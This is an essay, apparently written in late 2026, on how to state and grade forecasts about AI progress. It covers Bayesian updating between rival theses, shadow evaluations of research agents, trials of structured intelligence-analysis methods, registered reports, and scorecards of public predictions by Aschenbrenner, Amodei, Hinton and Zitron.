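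The part about discovery has failed in mathematics, more than two years before its date. The Riemann proof is a debatable example, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A clearer example is the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that answers it with a counterexample. One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument and the company's researchers then confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Such results are not rare. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

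The teams could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that people still chose the problems. They never defined "independently" or "science", so nobody can refute either reply. A better entry would have specified a field, how much help people could give, and who would judge the result. If the teams want to keep the forecast for laboratory science, they should write down that narrower version now.

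### When an event surprises both sides

An event that is equally unlikely under two theses doesn't change the odds between them, but it should lower belief in both if it was likely under some third view. Suppose a reader of the joint statement gave each team's thesis a 45% chance and other views 10%, and thought independent discoveries by the end of 2026 were 5% likely under each thesis and 50% likely under the other views. After the discoveries, each team's thesis falls to about 24% and the other views rise to 53%. The reader has to set aside the 10% beforehand, because anyone can invent a view afterwards that would have predicted the event.

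The two teams may have given different probabilities to independent discovery by early 2029, however. The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Since strong AGI could do research as well as top scientists, they must have thought independent discovery by early 2029 at least as likely as strong AGI by then. If they gave it a 35% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 5%, both teams could honestly sign a statement that it would probably not happen, yet the event would favour AI 2027 by seven to one. A reader who had thought the two theses equally likely would then give AI 2027 a probability of about 88%.

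In reality the shift should be smaller. The discoveries so far are in mathematics, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected fast progress, and were made without strong AGI. But the example shows how much information the teams lost by writing "probably" instead of two numbers. They might have found a disagreement if they had compared probabilities rather than asking which events only one side expected.

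The adversarial collaboration asked participants how likely it was that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists. The median sceptic gave such a result a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, so the people less worried about AI were, if anything, less surprised by the proof.

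Neither group thought a solution would matter much, either, so even an astonishing one is weak evidence for or against their views. Combining each group's medians gives a solution a likelihood ratio for catastrophe of about 0.8 among the worried and 1.2 among the sceptics, which would make the worried group slightly less worried and the sceptics slightly more. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, and they may feel differently now that it has happened. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of such a proof as a long-recognised warning sign.

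### Testing the disputed step directly

At the end of the joint statement, the two teams promise to keep working on measures that could distinguish between the futures they expect. Those measures should target the step at which the theses diverge. In AI research, that step is from well-defined tasks to open-ended ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor's group has begun to test it using unpublished papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call these tests shadow evaluations.

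The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments on each paper's research question. The papers' authors then graded the agent's results from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). They gave its work on personas a 2 and its work on unfamiliar data a 1.

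The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Their research judgment was much worse. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, with 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures.

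Twelve of the study's coauthors recorded predictions before they saw any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs. Instead, the agents tended to drop exciting claims in favour of negative findings.

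The strength of these rejections as evidence depends on what the rival theses predicted for mid-2026. A team whose earliest median date for strong AGI is 2030 could easily have expected rejection too. If rejection was 80% likely under the AI 2027 view and 95% likely under the normal-technology view, the result favours the normal-technology view by only about 1.2 to 1. Two acceptances would have been much stronger evidence for the AI 2027 view.

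The dispute over bottlenecks that Toner and colleagues described also applies to one of the study's findings. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of the agents' internal review, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One side can take the agent's failure to act on good criticism as a sign of a lasting limit, while the other can argue that the reviewers are good enough to train the next agent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers might be useful for training, but point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise a good one.

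The design has other weaknesses. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have since shown similar faults on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

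Repeating the shadow evaluations would make them more useful, because the two theses predict increasingly different results as the years pass. The graders could receive papers by agents and by people without knowing which were which, and both teams could help choose the questions. Suppose AI 2027 gave a 60% chance that graders would accept at least half of the agents' papers by the end of 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 10%. A reader who initially thought the two theses equally likely would then give AI 2027 a probability of 86% if the agents succeeded and 31% if they failed.

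## Does committing in advance improve judgment?

Two teams that write down 60% and 10% for the same future event have committed themselves to a test, but this may not improve their judgment. Psychologists have checked parts of the idea in controlled trials, mostly by testing analysis of competing hypotheses, a matrix method in which analysts favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method has done badly, but most of the trials provide little evidence about indicators written in advance.

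### What intelligence agencies had measured

American intelligence agencies made much more use of such methods after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes, but did not find out whether they worked. Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts for the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016). None of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how often staff used the techniques or what difference they made. The agencies graded samples of finished reports for quality, but not for accuracy.

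Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished documents. Of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 23 showed no sign of a structured technique. Only three of the 63 documents contained a set of indicators. In one sample, most papers that described alternative scenarios gave no concrete signs of which one was coming true. One paper's main judgment was a tautology, so no event could have falsified it. Artner and colleagues thought papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but they did not check which papers turned out to be right.

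The few earlier experiments had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one of two trials published in 2000, but had little effect in the other. The research organisation MITRE (2004) tested the matrix method on 24 people and found that it reduced bias only among those who had never worked in intelligence, partly because the professionals showed less bias to begin with.

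### A trial with fifty analysts

In a larger trial at a British intelligence organisation, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*) randomly assigned 50 analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two equal groups. One group had half a day's training in the method and had to use it. The other group could work however it liked and was trained afterwards.

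Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's people. For each of 12 traits, such as being under 40 or practising a religion, the analysts knew how common it was in each tribe and whether the man had it. If the traits are independent, Bayes's rule gives the Conda tribe a 46% chance, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%.

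Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct answer, the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the method did harm. It is better evidence that the method did not help much, because the data are consistent with an improvement of about two points at most.

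The method did help analysts see which evidence mattered. The trained group's usefulness ratings for the traits had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real value, compared with 0.17 for the others. But this didn't lead to better answers, possibly because of the scoring rule. The rule counts only contradicting evidence, so a hypothesis that four items strongly support and a fifth strongly contradicts scores −2. It loses to a rival that one item mildly supports and another mildly contradicts, which scores −1. The rule also ignores how common each tribe was. Only three of the trained analysts used that information, compared with 13 of the others.

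Popper's point that one black swan disproves "all swans are white" applies only to universal claims. It doesn't justify counting only the evidence against other kinds of hypothesis, because they can be true despite exceptions. For example, a man who doesn't practise a religion may still belong to a tribe in which 90% of people do.

Defenders of the method can reply that few of the trained analysts followed it. Only five judged the hypotheses solely by the evidence inconsistent with them, as they had been taught, and most of the rest added up the evidence on both sides. The task also supplied all the hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether a matrix helps people think of others they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. But keeping track of messy evidence is part of what a matrix is for, so their argument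 isn't conclusive. Still, the trial tested the method as a working intelligence organisation taught it.

### Trials with vaguer evidence

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence closer to what analysts usually get. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included phrases such as "highly likely" and the letter-and-number grades that intelligence agencies give informants. Before seeing any case, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and grade. On several measures of consistency, the group using the matrix did no better than the control group.

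Participants had given their own numbers first, so Karvetski and Mandel could calculate what each of them should have concluded. For example, someone who took "likely" to mean 80%, and expected an informant to be right 70% of the time, should have been about 90% sure once both independently pointed to a gang. People in both groups tended to revise their beliefs less than their own numbers implied. Giving numbers first resembles writing likelihoods into an entry, so this result suggests that people who write them down should calculate the new belief rather than judge it afresh.

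Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people judged the same problem before and after using the matrix. Afterward, their probabilities were less coherent and the average of their answers was less accurate. Users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. A planner would make this mistake by counting shops and restaurants as separate evidence when both buy the same software.

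Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses taught to Britain's intelligence community, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix's layout separately on 161 staff and students at a British university. Putting the hypotheses in rows made people less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but Heuer's layout, which puts them in columns, did not. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so the matrix may address a weakness that many analysts don't have.

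### What made judgments more accurate

Simple arithmetic helped the 50 British analysts far more than the matrix did. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings the total to 100%. Corrections of this kind cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9, and averaging just two or three people's answers achieved most of that further gain.

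Some of that gain did not depend on what the analysts knew, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do. A planner comparing explanations for China's lag in AI could do the same with little effort. Three people would separately give probabilities for mutually exclusive explanations, and the planner would adjust each set to total 100% and average them.

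Training in probability can help too. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course of less than an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters who took the course were 6 to 11% more accurate than those who did not.

### Evidence that has not arrived yet

In these trials of the matrix, people sorted evidence they already had, whereas indicators are for evidence that has not yet arrived. There seems to be no published experiment that tests indicator lists directly, by having only one of two groups write them and then scoring both groups' beliefs as events unfold.

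The trial with 50 analysts is slightly relevant because the method's last step is to name future indicators. Eighteen of the 25 trained analysts named at least one, for a total of 68. Dhami and colleagues classed 22 as confirming the analyst's conclusion, 19 as disconfirming it and 27 as able to do either, so the largest group had no agreed meaning. Training in a method built around disproof therefore did not lead analysts to favour disconfirming indicators. No further evidence arrived, so the trial did not test whether the indicators would have changed anyone's mind.

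In another experiment, reported by Dhami and colleagues in 2024, 191 law students read about a suspect and then chose questions to investigate. Students trained in the matrix method chose more questions that could count against the suspect's guilt than questions that could confirm it, but so did the control group, who had only received information about cognitive bias. A short warning may therefore work as well as the matrix, or law students may not need either.

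Some evidence supports a simpler exercise. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have responded if the evidence had pointed the other way. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. The retail entry similarly requires its holder to state in advance what either result would mean.

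Deciding early what to look for may also improve judgment. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) tested a method for defining analytical questions in military surveillance. The results suggest that the method made participants more accurate by helping them notice important information they might otherwise have overlooked.

### Registered reports in psychology

Scientists have more experience than intelligence analysts of committing publicly to a test. Some psychology journals publish registered reports, which they accept or reject based on the question and methods, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered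 reports.

Psychologists' hypotheses can't really succeed 96% of the time. Scheel (2019) observed in *Positive result rates in psychology* that such high rates do not fit the field's low statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of them.

Dishonesty could explain part of the gap. Some researchers try one analysis after another until something works, or claim to have predicted a result that they only explained afterwards. But selective publication could produce the whole gap even if everyone were honest. Suppose that ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time, and that every success is published but only one failure in thirty is. Out of 100 studies, readers would see 44 successes and about two failures, a success rate of 96%.

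Registered reports guard against all these problems at once, so the comparison can't show which matters most. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses or for repeating doubtful studies, although Scheel and colleagues found that the gap was nearly as large when they excluded direct replications.

In ordinary pre-registration, researchers file a plan, but journals still choose papers after seeing the results. Filing a plan did not noticeably reduce the share of positive results, which averaged 69% in 193 pre-registered psychology studies and 68% in 193 similar studies without a plan. (These figures cover many results per study, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96% and 44%.) The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 instead of 116, so filing a plan may have encouraged better preparation.

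Registered reports gave readers a more accurate idea of how often hypotheses fail, but their lower success rate does not mean that the format improved anyone's hypotheses. A planner's AI predictions need the same protection from selective reporting. If an institute registers thirty predictions and publicises only the ones that come true, every success will be genuine, but readers will overestimate its judgment. The institute should publish the whole list at the start and appoint someone to report every result.

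### How experts explained failed forecasts

Even a complete record is of little use if people explain away its failures. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes forecasts from Tetlock's long study of political experts. In 1988, for example, experts forecast up to five years ahead on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev.

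Tetlock also asked experts what they made of the outcomes. In the chapter on theory-driven reasoning, he describes several defences that experts used more readily when their forecasts had failed. Some said they had been almost right. For example, people who had expected Communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could argue that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that only their timing was wrong and the event would still happen.

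Someone who predicted fast AI adoption could use the same defences if retail use reached only 38% by the end of 2028, short of the 40% threshold.

| Defence | What the person might say | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | "38% is practically 40%" | A probability for each range of results, so that a near miss has a fixed weight |
| Just off on timing | "It will get there in 2030" | Probabilities for later dates too, so that a delay also changes belief |
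| An outside shock | "A recession cut technology budgets" | The events that would void the entry |
| The right mistake | "It was better to prepare too early than too late" | The cost of each kind of error, kept separate from the probability |
| Nobody could have known | "Technology is unpredictable" | How much credit a successful forecast would deserve |

Any of these defences may be correct. A recession, for example, could delay spending on AI. But people apply them selectively. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom said they had almost been wrong.

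Tetlock's experts made these excuses even though they had stated in advance how likely the outcomes were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Tetlock used these likelihoods to calculate how much the experts should change their minds, and both foxes and hedgehogs changed them much less. Writing down likelihoods is therefore not enough if the same person decides years later how much to change their mind. If retail use reaches 40%, a colleague could enter the agreed 23% in the plan as soon as the deciding survey round comes in, and the holder would then have to argue for any other number.

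## AI claims made without tests, and how they were graded later

Most public claims about AI have no agreed figure like that 23%. Many lack a threshold and some lack a date, so anyone who checks them later has to choose how to judge them, already knowing what happened. That choice can decide the result. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often cite an accuracy of 86% for one set of his predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%, as he recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026).

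### Turning a prediction into a date

Even a prediction about timing can need interpretation. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare them, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and if it combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's. If it gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, because there were few predictions of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

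Graders had to interpret vaguer wording. "Within thirty years", written in 1990, could mean a deadline of 2020 or a range with its midpoint in 2005. Judged by the midpoint, the prediction had already failed by 2012, even though the 2020 deadline was still eight years away.

The database also seems to treat a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie as one prediction. The survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and it suggests that most computer scientists at the time expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. Counting each respondent separately would have made the early field look much less overconfident.

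The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be compared with the predictor's expected death fell within five years of it, which counts against the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

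That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. Their "experts" therefore included outsiders who relied on expert opinion, and their "non-experts" included AI researchers who had given reasons for their predictions. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

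Armstrong then compared four groups that Grace had used.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. People trying to build general AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That doesn't show which group was right, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding between the two authors for the mistake, which had stood for more than three years. Sotala also pointed out that Grace could find it because the two had published their data.

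### Deciding what the claimant meant

Armstrong and Sotala advise graders to look for the most reasonable testable version of a claim. They warn against exaggerating an argument one dislikes or weakening one that one favours until it is safe from disproof. Finding a fair version is harder when one remark contains several claims.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this as a miss. It counts the forecast as right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, as shown by falling demand or headcount, and wrong if the workforce kept growing. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

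Hinton made a forecast about software and gave advice about training doctors. The number of radiologists employed is a poor test of the forecast, because hospitals might hire more of them even if software read scans better. Radiologists have other duties, and somebody has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. To test the forecast, a grader would need to compare software with radiologists on the same scans in 2021.

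Headcount is a much better test of Hinton's advice. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist, so someone who ignored him and started training in 2016 would have joined a growing profession around 2021. The site also cites a 2025 article describing a significant shortage of radiologists. Following the advice would have made that shortage worse, so "missed" is a fair grade for the part of the remark that a hospital could have acted on.

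Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, separately checked the site's verdict and agreed with it. Their agreement is some evidence that the rule was easy to apply, but not that it was the right rule. The site opened its entry on Hinton in June 2026, when it was already well known that radiologists still had jobs.

A dispute about open-weight models depended even more on how to read the original claim. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and urged the United States to guard its laboratories' secrets much more closely. A scorecard published in June 2026 graded eight of the essay's predictions.

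| Prediction | Evidence in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on a benchmark of knowledge work | On track |
| More computing power and better algorithms each multiply effective computing by about three a year | An earlier audit found this roughly right | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Ahead of the essay's projections | On track |
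| Open-source models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Best open-weight models three to six months behind | Wrong |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Strong at coding, but no independent research from start to finish | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Growing involvement, but no project | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | None yet due | Too early |
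| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | None yet due | Too early |

The person who graded these predictions updates the verdicts on a website they run, and disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and drafting. They expected the most disagreement over the one "wrong" verdict.

On a narrow reading, the essay claimed only that the very best models would remain proprietary, which they have. On a broad reading, it claimed that open models would fall behind and leave whoever guarded its secrets with a lasting lead. The grader chose the broad reading because a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the essay that way. The essay's policy advice also depends on it. If a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, treating the best model's weights as a state secret delays the rival by only a few months.

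One reader replied that this was a miss but not a clear one. The reader thought open models were still far behind, and pointed out that investors were putting enormous sums into the leading companies, presumably because they expected a lasting advantage. The grader answered that investors might be paying for a company to be first, even if others could soon follow. But the grader conceded that "open models will fade" and "proprietary models will have a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and that a reasonable person could judge the first wrong and the second unresolved. Grading the two claims separately would have settled most of the argument.

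Some American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The grader thinks this strengthens the case against the essay, because an advantage that rivals can copy cheaply won't last. But the grader describes the essay's premise as the claim that whoever locks down the secrets gains the advantage. Copying from models that anyone can query is a weak test of that premise unless the laboratories had already locked them down as the essay asked. DeepSeek's own advances in model design are better evidence against the premise, because American secrecy would not have prevented them.

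The grader stated in advance what would reverse the verdict, which few graders do. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two successive generations of models. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still only months behind, so the condition is far from being met.

Another grader would have trouble applying this condition, though, because it doesn't specify which tests measure the gap, whose releases count as a generation, or how long to keep watching. If the gap stayed at twelve months for years, the verdict would still be "wrong", although most people would call that a lasting lead. How much a lead matters also depends on the rest of Aschenbrenner's thesis. A six-month lead could give a country an enormous advantage if an intelligence explosion begins in 2028, but even 18 months may matter little if progress is slow. The grader would do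 better to set a separate threshold for each case.

### Choosing whose code to count

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He did not say whose code he meant. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* compares the claim with what it calls the most generous public figures for large technology companies, which put AI's share at 25–30%. AI Forecast Ledger also grades the claim as a miss.

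The result looks different inside Amodei's own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Amodei's claim failed badly if we count the whole industry and hold him to the deadline, but it may be right, or nearly right, if we count only Anthropic's code and allow an eight-month delay, since "more than 80%" could include 90%. The first reading is fairer because an ordinary listener would not take "code" to mean one company's code. A university deciding how many programmers to train would also need the industry-wide reading.

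A grade of "missed" doesn't show how a forecast compared with its rivals. Suppose another forecaster had said in early 2025 that AI's share at Anthropic would stay below 10% until mid-2026. That forecast would have been wrong by more than 70 percentage points. Amodei's figure was less than ten points too high, though AI's share got that close later than he predicted. An engineering manager at an AI company would have planned better by believing Amodei. Grading him against the alternatives that people took seriously at the time would show this, but only if somebody had recorded them.

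AI's share of code also depends on how much code is written in total. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. If a team's output grows eightfold while its people write as much code as before, AI accounts for seven of every eight lines, or 87.5%. AI's share can therefore come close to 90% without AI replacing any code that people would have written. Many people who heard Amodei's claim probably imagined nine-tenths of programmers' work disappearing. That is a different prediction, and testing it requires a different measure, such as hours of work or the number of programmers employed.

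The first row of the *Situational Awareness* scorecard has the same difficulty. A score of 83% on a knowledge-work benchmark suggests that models are outpacing college graduates, but newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The average graduate probably wouldn't meet that standard either, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. But whether the prediction counts as "on track" depends on whether a model has to do well on a test or do a job.

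### Choosing which claims to grade

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a widely read newsletter, has argued since 2024 that AI is a bubble. Luu became interested in Zitron's record after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked it, so Zitron was not chosen at random from AI sceptics. *Futurist predictions*, an earlier review by Luu, took its forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, regardless of their track records.

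Luu tried to avoid picking only the worst predictions. Luu got a list from ChatGPT without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts. ChatGPT had sometimes misread them, usually in a way that would have made Zitron wrong. Luu also removed predictions that no evidence could refute and ones that were almost certain to come true.

Zitron did very badly on the remaining claims. He had said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that somebody should have been fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of 2025. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more entries. Zitron expected the coding tool Cursor to sell cheaply and thought even $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026".

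Claims with no deadline were harder to grade. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", without saying when it would die. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, but Luu accepts that a company could be dying and not yet dead. Luu therefore checked Zitron's reasoning. Zitron had argued that Meta, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow, but all three were growing quickly.

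The Reddit post marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu left the prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

Luu graded Zitron on his exact words and so did not record a miss, while the *Situational Awareness* grader did not let Aschenbrenner rely on a narrow reading. Each decision is defensible, but the two records can't be compared because they were graded by different standards. A grader comparing optimists with sceptics should apply one standard to both or report the result under each reading.

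Leaving out near-certainties also has a large effect on a score. Zitron attached no probabilities to his predictions, so a grader has to infer them from his tone. Luu would put several of the failed predictions at 99.9999%. Ten failures at that confidence have an average Brier score of 2.00, the worst possible, while answering 50% every time scores 0.50. Adding ten truisms that came true would improve the average to 1.00, although Zitron would have shown no more insight. Reading the same angry sentences as 70% confidence would improve the average for the failures alone to 0.98. Luu was right to exclude the truisms, and the failures look bad at either confidence, but a precise score would mostly reflect the grader's choices.

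Luu expects the review to contain mistakes. A reader had already pointed out that one prediction was probably about GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Luu finds that reading many bad arguments in a row makes a grader careless, and suggests that several people grading independently would do better.

Zitron does not appear to have answered Luu directly. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) describes a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Zitron, asked about wrong predictions, said he had learned a lot in two years. In November, Zitron complained in *Premium* (2026) that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that "being early is the same thing as being wrong".

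Tetlock's experts used this defence when they said that only their timing was off. It could be correct for a claim that investors will lose their money, since a crash in 2028 could still prove that claim right. It doesn't work for the claim that AI had stopped improving. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) quotes Zitron writing in 2024 that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". Models then improved greatly, and the cost of matching GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level, so no future event can make that prediction come true.

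The Argument also traces how Zitron's reasons changed while his conclusion stayed the same. In 2024 and 2025 he mainly argued that businesses weren't using AI and that it earned too little. By 2026 many businesses were paying for it, and he was putting much more weight on accusations that AI companies had invented their revenue. The new reason rescues his conclusion, and it could be tested, because publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts. Zitron could say now which figures in those accounts would prove him wrong.

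He has moved away from giving dates. Luu quotes him saying that it "isn’t super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bubble's popping would involve. Luu found that most of the forecaster's new predictions after November 2025 were either impossible to refute or not yet due. Public grading may encourage this, because forecasters who stop giving dates also stop being marked wrong. A grader can reduce this incentive by reporting how many claims were too vague to grade, alongside the hits and misses.

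AI Forecast Ledger's headline figure is one hit among five settled forecasts, or 20%. But the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people who study AI are right. The single hit, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had a date and a threshold.

Graders often leave out the claims that matter most to a planner. Tsai quotes a reader who agrees with Zitron that OpenAI and Anthropic won't earn enough to meet their commitments, and that overbuilding data centres could damage insurers and private lenders. Neither claim has a date, and a wrong guess about Gemini's users is very weak evidence against either. The Argument takes a similar worry seriously and suggests that competition between the two companies could bankrupt the loser. Zitron's record is a good reason to distrust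 his judgment, but a bank deciding whether to lend to a data centre needs evidence about the data centre's customers.

Aschenbrenner's better record has the same limitation. Three of his four settled or partly settled predictions are on track, but they concern spending, computing power and test scores, which are linked because spending buys computing power and computing power raises scores. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly could have predicted all three as well. The case for a government AGI project depends on the intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage, neither of which anyone can grade yet. The scorecard's author acknowledges that concrete claims are easiest to grade, so any scorecard tends to favor them over strategic ones. The author also left AI revenue out of the scorecard's eight rows. Aschenbrenner's essay had sketched about $100 billion a year, and the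 most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

Zitron has made a strategic claim that is almost specific enough to grade. Heer reports that he told *Vanity Fair* that large language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" once you remove the "insane financialization". OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, and The Argument quotes Zitron's own figure of at least $2.3 billion for Anthropic in April. At those rates, the two companies take in over $50 billion a year, so the claim is already false unless removing the financialization excludes a large part of that revenue. To make the claim testable, Zitron would have to say which customers' payments don't count, perhaps those of start-ups that spend investors' money on AI, and name the year in which the remaining revenue will still be below $30 billion.

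## AI claims made with tests, and what happened at the deadline

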